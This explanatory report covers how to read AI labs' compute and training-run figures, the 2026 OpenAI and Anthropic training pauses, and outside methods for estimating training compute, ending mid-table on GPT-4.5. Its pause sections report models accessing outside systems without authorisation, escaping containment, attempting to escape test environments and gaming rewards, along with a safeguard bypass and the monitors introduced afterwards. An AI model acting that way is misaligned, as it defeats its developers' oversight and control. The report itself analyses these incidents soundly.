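# Reading changes in AI labs' reported compute use and training-run disclosures

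## What compute figures measure

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, in chip-hours or in dollars. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They rarely publish compute figures, and the ones they do publish take different forms, such as power capacity at the end of one year, the bill for half of another, or an upper limit on the size of some models. Governments, investors and safety researchers use these figures to judge how fast a lab is moving. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed pauses and delays in their training, and readers began to look in the same figures for signs that a lab had stopped training.

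When a reported compute figure drops or a lab goes quiet, an analyst must judge whether training has stopped. Direct evidence is scarce. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on the announcement by Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. Compute figures can fill part of that gap, provided the analyst knows what each one measures. Three different quantities are called compute, and a stopped run affects each of them differently.

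### Fleet, use and run size

A lab's fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, owned or rented, so a fleet figure needs a date. OpenAI has disclosed the size of its fleet in electrical power, at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, converts the last figure into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, and the conversion compares chips by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second.

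Compute used per month or per quarter is a flow, so any figure for it must state the period it covers. Labs could report it in chip-hours or FLOP, but the public figures are nearly always for spending. Compute and related infrastructure cost Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported from the company's prospectus. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone at nearly $10 billion.

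The size of a training run is the total number of operations the chips carried out for it, measured in FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the machine's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

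Capacity at a point in time and spending over a year are different quantities, so comparing two labs on each can give different ratios. According to a leaked OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year, because those chips would count fully towards year-end capacity but add little to the year's spending. Epoch AI lists this among its possible explanations, along with cheaper chips and differences in accounting.

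If a lab halts a large run halfway through, its fleet stays the same size and its spending hardly changes, because it owes rent on its chips whether or not they are busy. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long-term contracts, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice (Willison 2026, quoting SpaceX's prospectus). Even the number of operations per month may hold steady if the lab gives the chips other work. Only the run's own total is sure to stop growing, and labs seldom publish that total while the run is under way.

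### The arithmetic of a run

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to work out the size of a run. An analyst can count the operations that the model's design and training data require, or multiply hardware by time. The hardware route ties a run to a fleet:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It is well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

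*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of accounting, gives the H100 chip's rated speed as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, or about 10^15. At that speed, 50,000 H100s would do 5 × 10^19 operations per second. At 35% utilisation they would do 1.75 × 10^19, which over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Because the factors are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. The same H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the format behind Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, and using that rating here would give 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Leaving out utilisation would give 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler leave it out of a simplified illustration in which one A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so their figure is the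 chip's theoretical maximum.

Training compute depends on the product of chip count and running time, so it can be estimated when a lab discloses only chip-time. OpenAI reported that one of its 2020 image models took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied this by the chip's rated speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, without needing to know how many chips ran for how many days. But because 100,000 chips running for 50 days give the same total as 50,000 chips running for 100 days, the total doesn't show when a run began, how long it took or whether it paused for two weeks partway through.

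The 50,000 chips in the example are about 3% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. A fleet of one million H100-equivalents, roughly the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at that date, could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days at the same utilisation if it did nothing else. Even a run as large as Grok 4's, spread over 100 days, would need only about 165,000 H100s. These figures are rough because H100-equivalents are based on chips' rated speeds, but even allowing for considerable error, halting a single run of this size would have almost no visible effect on the fleet or on a quarter's spending.

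### What the chips are doing

AI labs use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) training, experiments and inference. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text and code. RL training comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well. Kaplan describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. In experiments, researchers test ideas before using them in a final training run, which produces a released model. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or inside the lab.

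The same fleet of chips serves all four uses. Anthropic's prospectus calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, but does not disclose how the company decides the split. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer demand to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). However, when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to a lab's model through its own cloud service, the lab may have no control over the chips involved and so be unable to use them for research. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding these chips can change the estimate of a lab's compute by 10 to 25%.

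Accounting categories do not match the four uses of compute. Anthropic counts the cost of serving paying customers as cost of revenue, while its research and development category includes training, experiments and internal use of Claude. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went to these three uses combined in the first half of 2026. A lab could stop pretraining, have its staff and their AI agents use its existing models more on the same chips, and report the same figure.

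The total for a training run also depends on which stages are counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute, and 14% in nearly the largest case they knew of. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to raise a model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The choice made little difference in 2024. Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the Act was being drafted, but that RL and other later methods can now use significant amounts, which the rules often miss. Two totals published a year apart may therefore differ because only one includes RL training.

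The interpretation of Anthropic's recent figure depends heavily on its wording. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification on Twitter that the 10^26 FLOP limit includes RL training. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more.

### Where the figures come from

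An analyst has seven kinds of source. Most cover a lab's chip fleet or its spending, and few can be used to estimate the size of a training run without several assumptions.

- Lab statements and system cards, the reports that labs publish with a new model on its abilities and risks, can bear on all three quantities. OpenAI's gigawatts describe a fleet and Kaplan's 10^26 FLOP describes runs. Testimony belongs here too: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a court that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is a flow. Statements are also usually the only public source for the dates on which training starts and stops, and the lab chooses what to include.

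- Company accounts bear on the flow, in dollars and by quarter or half-year. False statements in them carry legal risk. Now and then a filing has something on a run as well: SpaceX's prospectus mentioned in May 2026 that Grok 5 was in training at its Colossus II data centre, though without giving a size.

- Cloud and chip sales bear on the fleet, but they reveal who owns the chips more readily than who uses them. Five cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from such firms. Sales also run ahead of use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reckons that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two.

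- Outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's, exist for all three quantities. They combine the other kinds of source, so they inherit the gaps, and the better ones come with a range. For OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents the 90% range runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

- Token counts bear on one part of the flow, inference. Tokens are the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes, and some customers pay by the token. The compute behind each token keeps changing, however. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, so a steep rise in tokens may need only a modest rise in compute.

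- Imagery of data centres, taken from satellites or from the ground, bears on the fleet. Buildings and cooling equipment give an idea of a site's power, and power gives an idea of the number of chips, since Epoch AI computes a site's demand as chip power times chip count, with allowances for the rest of the server and for the building. The servers for the 50,000 chips of the worked example would draw about 64 megawatts before cooling. A photograph cannot reveal whether those chips are training a model or answering customers.

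- Leaks and press reports can bear on any of the three, and their quality depends on who is talking. The memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts was OpenAI's, written for its own investors about a competitor. Some reports hold up well. In May 2026 Epoch AI passed on a report that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The prospectus that came out in October gave $8.95 billion for the two quarters together.

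## What counts as a pause: the cases of 2026

Outsiders can rarely identify a stopped run from compute figures, so most of what they know about pauses comes from the labs' own announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic made four such announcements in the second half of 2026. The first three followed incidents in which models under training or testing accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Headlines called all three pauses in training, although the labs had stopped very different amounts of work. The fourth announced a new date for a run that had not begun.

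### Pauses, delays and holds

A pause is a deliberate stop of training work, made for a stated reason and with the intention of deciding whether to resume. It covers work under way and jobs that would have started during the stop, such as the next round of RL training on a model already in development. Hardware faults, the ordinary end of a run and the cancellation of a project are not pauses.

A delay postpones a run that has not begun to a new date. A hold also applies to a run that has not begun, but the lab sets a condition for starting instead of a new date. A hold can last indefinitely without the lab breaking any promise, and it can end without anyone outside the lab hearing of it.

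Readers often take three other measures for pauses:

- A halt to releases keeps a finished model from customers while training goes on. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld in April. A halt of this kind reduces the inference a lab would have done for customers and need not touch its training.
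- A cap on size limits the operations that any one run may use. A lab can keep training below its cap for as long as it likes. Neither lab announced a cap in the four cases, and Kaplan's figure of 10^26 FLOP describes past runs without limiting future ones.
- A shift of chips to other work changes what the fleet is doing but leaves its size and cost as they were.

In policy debates, "pause" can also mean that all the leading labs stop together. Anthropic wrote in a June report, quoted by Goldstein, that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in multiple countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. None of the 2026 cases came close to that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to the AI newsletter thezvi, whose author takes him to mean a stop by Anthropic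 or American labs without China.

Five questions make an announcement easier to compare with others:

1. Which work stopped? A stop to RL training leaves pretraining free to go on, and a stop to evaluations may involve no training at all.
2. How large a share of the lab's work was it, in chips, spending or runs?
3. From when to when did it last? The date of the announcement is usually neither the start nor the end.
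4. What continued? The lab goes on paying for its chips, so it has every reason to give them something else to do.
5. What would allow a restart? A date arrives by itself, whereas a model can fail a safety test.

### OpenAI, July and August

The main document for the first case, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), describes several overlapping measures. Immediately after an incident in July, the company paused inference with its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before letting it resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. At publication, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and many workloads involving an upcoming model called Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems.

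OpenAI restricted Astra for a separate reason. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, the top level in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

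The two-week stop covered only RL training. OpenAI did not list pretraining among the work it had stopped, and it kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), whose headline is broader than the event, reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Alex Heath, a journalist who interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two-week pause had affected Astra and that the run on hold was for a future model. The hold would therefore not have shown up as a delay to Astra.

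OpenAI gave no figure in chips, dollars or operations for the share that was paused. The closest it came was saying that "a significant number" of workloads remained paused.

OpenAI used the two-week pause to harden its research environments, test them by attacking them and extend its monitoring, and this work was the condition for ending the pause. Before resuming the run on hold, OpenAI wanted smaller runs to provide more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

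OpenAI did not publish the dates of the two weeks either. The Russian outlet The Insider, citing The Guardian, reported that the company would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would return to its usual pace. Other dates still limit when the pause could have started. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and halted its cyber evaluations, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on LessWrong. The RL pause was part of the response, so it presumably began no earlier than that. By 18 August OpenAI was writing about the pause in the past tense, so a full two weeks must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI therefore disclosed the pause between 14 and 30 days after it began.

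Part of this came out earlier, in the first week of August, when a member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the remark on 7 August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. Neither that article nor OpenAI's own post the same day mentioned a stop to RL training.

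### What the 20% monitoring cost means

OpenAI's August measures also added a use of compute. Automated monitors now read the internal activity, reasoning and actions of its models during all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time. For Astra, they cover every use with tools. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a good deal between workloads.

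If the monitored inference occupies 100,000 chips, the monitors need about 20,000 more. A lab with no spare chips must fit both into the original 100,000, which leaves 100,000 / 1.2, or about 83,000, for the inference. The inference slows by a sixth, although the number of busy chips and the bill stay the same.

The 20% applies only to inference. An RL run uses part of its compute for inference, as the model attempts tasks, and part for updating the model from the results. If the two parts were equal, monitoring would add about 10% to the run's compute. The effect on OpenAI's fleet depends on how much of its work the monitors cover, which the company has not disclosed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. If the covered inference took up a tenth of the fleet, the monitors would use 2% of the fleet.

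A spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the monitoring systems. Both statements describe chips being moved to different work. In OpenAI's accounts, this kind of safety measure would appear as research spending, and an analyst watching total compute would see no change or a small rise.

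### Anthropic, August

On 31 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic described its own stops in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models, both the evaluations run by outside partners and, briefly, its own. It had also paused RL training of those models for several weeks in what it called higher-risk environments. An RL environment is a set of tasks that a model practises on, with a way of scoring its attempts.

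Anthropic gave no number for how much of its RL training the pause affected. It wrote that the majority of RL had resumed, which could suggest that most of it had stopped, but it described only the higher-risk environments as paused. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, a broader description than Anthropic's. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that pretraining stopped in August.

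The restart was piecemeal. Anthropic built an automated detector for attempts to escape a test environment and ran it in the environments it reopened. Some of the others were waiting for manual review, and some for a new version of the detector.

The start date must again be inferred. Anthropic said it had made the changes over the past month, and it had reported the first incidents on 30 July. If "several weeks" means at least three, the pause in RL environments began between about 30 July and 10 August, and the public learned of it three to five weeks later.

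Going by those dates, the pause was in force on 14 August. Anthropic said that day that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The statement is compatible with the pause, because a lab can stop some environments without pausing its models. But Axios concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were diverging, and The Next Web wrote that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Both outlets were following the subject closely, yet their accounts were roughly the opposite of what was happening in Anthropic's RL training.

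The post also reported that in April Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repair. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining or RL for a time to work on safeguards. Most of these teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, which covered the post, described the reassignment as though it were under way, which would date it several months too late.

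Anthropic did not describe any training run as having stopped in April, so the freeze was a shift of effort, not a pause. It may still have slowed progress as much as a short pause would have. The training environments went unchanged for a month while some of the pretraining staff worked on something else, which is a real slowdown even if the fleet was fully busy throughout.

In a smaller episode in February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards, and resumed from a copy saved before the problem began. Whether those three days count toward the model's training compute depends on whether the total includes all the compute used or only the compute that shaped the final model.

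### OpenAI, September

OpenAI's second stop was the broadest of the year. On 20 September it ended a training run after an incident, and it "subsequently decided to pause all other training", along with evaluation and tool-using inference, for its most capable models (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). Tool-using inference means running a model that can act through other software, for example by searching the web or executing code. OpenAI said it defined the term broadly.

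OpenAI did not say how many models counted as "most capable" or what part of its fleet they used. Under its wording, work on smaller models could have continued. The wording also seems to cover any pretraining of a top model, but OpenAI mentioned only RL training and internal inference when work restarted, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it is unclear whether a large pretraining run was under way in September.

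OpenAI set two conditions for restarting: it had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and test the system further by attacking it. Teams of its own AI agents did much of the attacking and found flaws that OpenAI fixed. The testing also used compute, but OpenAI did not say how much. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not resume the run in which the incident had occurred and planned a new one with additional alignment work. For that model, OpenAI lost the whole abandoned run, not just the days of the pause.

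OpenAI counts 11 days, from 20 September until training resumed on 1 October. The wider stop began after the first run ended and no later than about 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed it, so it lasted between 6 and 11 days.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, in a statement reported by Reuters and carried in The Straits Times as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the 22 days before that, anyone relying on public statements would have thought its frontier training was still stopped. Measuring the pause from one announcement to the other gives 28 days, two and a half times its actual length.

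### Anthropic's next pretraining run

The fourth case, in which Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, is a delay. The company had told investors about it before the 30 November announcement, in the October prospectus included in its S-1 filing.

The affected work was a single pretraining run that had not begun, so no chips fell idle and no spending stopped. Work already under way could continue, and the chips meant for the new run were available for two months for RL training, experiments or customer use.

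A training run that starts two months late may finish less than two months late. Suppose the lab had planned to use 50,000 chips for 100 days. If it starts 60 days late but uses 100,000 chips, the same amount of computation takes 50 days, and the run ends only 10 days behind schedule. This assumes that the larger cluster runs as efficiently as the smaller one, which is optimistic, but a growing fleet makes some catching up likely. An analyst would need the size of the run and the number of chips, as well as the new start date, to estimate how late the run will finish.

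The restart depends on a date, January. In August Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a safety bar rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run was closer to her standard than setting a new start month, although a start month is much easier for outsiders to follow.

### How long the public waited

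The table gives the main events of each case, with the two earlier or smaller measures that the labs disclosed alongside them.

| Event | Began | First public mention | Lag | Restart, and when it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: freeze on changes to RL environments | April | 31 August | 4 to 5 months | After about a month; 31 August |
| OpenAI: two-week pause in RL training | 19 July to 4 August | 18 August | 14 to 30 days | By 18 August; same day |
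| OpenAI: hold on largest planned RL run | Not published | 18 August | Unknown | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic: pause in higher-risk RL environments | About 30 July to 10 August | 31 August | 3 to 5 weeks | Mostly over by 31 August; same day |
| OpenAI: restrictions on Astra work | 7 August | 7 August | None | Many workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: pause for most capable models | 20 September | About 25 September | About 5 days | 1 October; 23 October |
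| Anthropic: later start for pretraining | Run was due in November | October, in the S-1 | None: disclosed before the run was due | Planned for January |

There is no sign that any outsider noticed any of these events before the lab or one of its employees mentioned it. The best early clue, the remark at Black Hat, came from an OpenAI employee. In Anthropic's case, the press had the story backwards until the company corrected it. Outsiders could not have detected the delay to its pretraining run, because a run that has not started leaves no trace. Whether anyone can now confirm the labs' accounts is a separate question.

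Company accounts appear weeks after the period they cover. Each of the three training pauses lasted a few weeks at most, and the lab disclosed it before the accounts for that period could have come out. For short stops, then, a lab's statement is likely to arrive first and contain more detail. Spending and fleet figures would matter more for a stop that lasted several months or one that a lab kept quiet about. The table can't include stops that labs kept quiet about, so its average lag is probably shorter than the true one.

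### An order that cut use without stopping training

Goldstein recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect at 5:23pm on a Friday and shut both models down, according to thezvi's *AI #173*. The administration had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and wanted Anthropic to fix it first. The models were still offline on the seventh day but had returned by the end of August, when Anthropic was again writing about customers who used Fable 5.

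The newsletter called this a pause in an issue titled "AI Pauses". Judged by the five questions, it looks quite different from the others. Inference for customers stopped, but nothing in either account suggests that the order applied to training. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The government, not the lab, decided on the stop and set the condition for ending it.

The order also became public almost at once, because users notice when a model disappears. Tokens served would have fallen, and revenue might have too, while the chips that had been running the two models became free for research. If Anthropic used them that way, its training would have sped up during the most visible stop of the year. An analyst who treated customer use as a sign of training would have wrongly inferred a training pause in June and missed the real one in September, when training of OpenAI's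 most capable models had stopped.

### Pacing as moving resources

Both labs now talk about "pacing" more often than pausing. Anthropic defines pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done largely by AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, judged the term too vague to guide policy and proposed a two-part definition.

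A regulator or the industry would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff away from that work. It could use them instead to spread existing AI more widely, through inference and new applications, or to do research that makes further automation safer, so it would not have to switch off any chips.

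OpenAI's move of compute to monitoring and alignment research fits this description, and so does its use of the September pause for security testing. Anthropic's delay fits only if the chips meant for the pretraining run went to one of the permitted uses. Moving them to serving customers would show up in the company's accounts, but moving them to safety research would not, because pretraining already counts as research there.

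IFP's proposal also addresses a complaint about the 2026 stops. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Axios noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control, arguing that a lone pause could leave less careful developers in the lead. The restrictions on Astra followed from a rule that OpenAI had already published, but neither lab tied the length of its other stops to a threshold set in advance.

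But a lab could satisfy IFP's definition while its models improved faster than ever. IFP concedes that paced research "might still involve much faster improvements in AI capabilities than today". This is a serious problem because IFP also warns that rapid progress could leave too little time to prepare defences against new cyber and biological threats, and that a lab's monitoring could fall further behind its models. Moving chips out of the riskiest research does not prevent either if progress continues quickly elsewhere. The permitted uses may also speed up progress, since serving more customers brings in money for more chips, and better monitoring lets a lab resume large runs sooner.

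IFP would reply that the aim is to reduce risk and that speed is acceptable once safeguards keep up. It also thinks a badly designed stop could lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres, or forfeit the benefits of AI that is already safe to use. This is a reasonable argument for moving resources when the risky work is narrow and easy to separate from the rest. The argument is weaker if, as Anthropic's own accounts suggest, the same chips and many of the same staff move between training, experiments and products.

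Much therefore depends on where the thresholds are set. IFP lists research "above a certain speed" as one possible target, and such a threshold would answer most of the objection. It would also require measuring the speed of research inside a lab, and counting chips or dollars would not be enough for that.

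## How outsiders estimate the size of a training run

Labs seldom publish the size of a training run, so outsiders estimate it, usually after the model's release, using whatever method the public information allows. Many of these estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's guide to the database, *Estimation*, recommends counting operations over counting chips, and using test scores when a lab has published almost nothing.

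### Counting the operations

The most reliable method ignores the hardware. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token of text it reads, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

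FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula for training compute counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For a model with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If only one parameter in eight is active and an analyst counts them all, the estimate will be eight times too high.

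Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, whose 405 billion parameters are all active, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the same formula, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. So Meta used nearly the same amount of text as in the example above and about 11 times the compute.

The formula is a shortcut, and an example in Epoch AI's guide shows how rough it is. For the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, Epoch AI counted 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP layer by layer. The short formula, applied to the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% more. Most of the excess comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold parameters but do almost no arithmetic. These tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in a large modern model.

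The method assumes that the lab has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text, counting repeated passes over the same text. It covers only pretraining. Epoch AI records later fine-tuning in a separate column, so its headline figure for a model can leave out compute that a lab would include in its own total.

### Chips multiplied by time

When a lab keeps a model's size secret, analysts can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time, as in the earlier 50,000-chip example. Epoch AI ranks this method second because analysts usually have to guess the utilisation. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the chips' rated speed, so that guess alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.7.

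The number format can matter more. MedBERT's developers reported training their small medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but not which arithmetic precision they used or whether they used the chip's specialised cores. Epoch AI reckons these missing details could change the compute estimate fourfold. It also counts all operations equally, whatever their number format.

The chip count often comes from satellite images, leaks or an executive's remarks, and the analyst has to assume that all those chips worked on the run from start to finish. If a lab paused a run for 14 of its 100 days and outsiders knew only the first and last dates, they would overestimate its compute by about 16%, which is within the uncertainty of their guess about utilisation.

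### Spending divided by price

An analyst who knows what a run cost can divide that by the hourly rental price of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiply by the chip's peak speed and utilisation. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, which at 35% utilisation yield about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. With prices from $1.50 to $3 and utilisation from 30 to 50%, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used this method to estimate the training compute of Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, based on its known training cost and the cloud provider Scaleway's rates.

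The cost of a single run is hard to find because labs' accounts and leaked budgets cover a year of work, most of which never goes into a released model. Using documents that OpenAI showed investors, Epoch AI puts the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and about $2 billion for research compute. It adds the two together because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them. Treating the $3 billion as the cost of that year's largest run would greatly overestimate it, as the GPT-4.5 example below shows.

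### Working back from test scores

For many closed models, outsiders have no model size, chip count or cost to work from. In those cases Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across the available benchmarks. Epoch AI used this method to estimate compute for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

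Epoch AI tested how well imputation works by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP against a true 3.0 × 10^24. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2, from another Chinese developer, was 4.6 times too high. The estimate for Llama-3 405B was a third too low when Epoch AI hid only that model and a fifth too high when it hid the whole Llama-3 family. Five of the seven estimates in the test were too high.

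Imputing compute from scores will probably overestimate it for an efficient lab. The curve assumes that every model turns compute into scores about as well as the reference models did, so gains from better methods are counted as extra compute. To reduce this problem, Epoch AI limited its reference set to models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family. It did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, because the result would probably have been too high. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do more computation when answering and so may not fit the same curve.

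Imputing training compute from benchmark scores is nearly useless for spotting a slowdown. If a lab halved its training compute and made up for it with better algorithms, its scores would stay the same, and so would the imputed figure. Epoch AI itself advises against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute.

### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

In its guide, Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry by the width of a 90% interval. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate that requires guessing only the utilisation still counts as "confident". The MedBERT estimate might drop to "likely" because the number format is missing. Entries that require guessing both the running time and the hardware, such as the guide's example of GPT-4, are usually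 "speculative".

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP uses the labels high-precision, low-precision and speculative. These don't map neatly onto the guide's grades, since GPT-4 is listed as low-precision. Nine of the models have high-precision figures, and none of those nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the speculative entries have no number. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out.

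The estimates are least precise for the companies whose pauses people most want to detect. The high-precision entries are mainly for models from developers that published details, such as Meta and Nvidia, and from xAI, whose hardware and training times were unusually public.

### The GPT-4.5 range

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without saying how much compute it took. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run from three inputs, because it had better evidence on the cluster and the running time than on the number of operations. It placed the run at a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, which it had studied in satellite images, and thought training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. For each input it gave a 10th and a 90th percentile estimate, meaning it saw an 80% chance that the true value lay between them.

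| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.8 |
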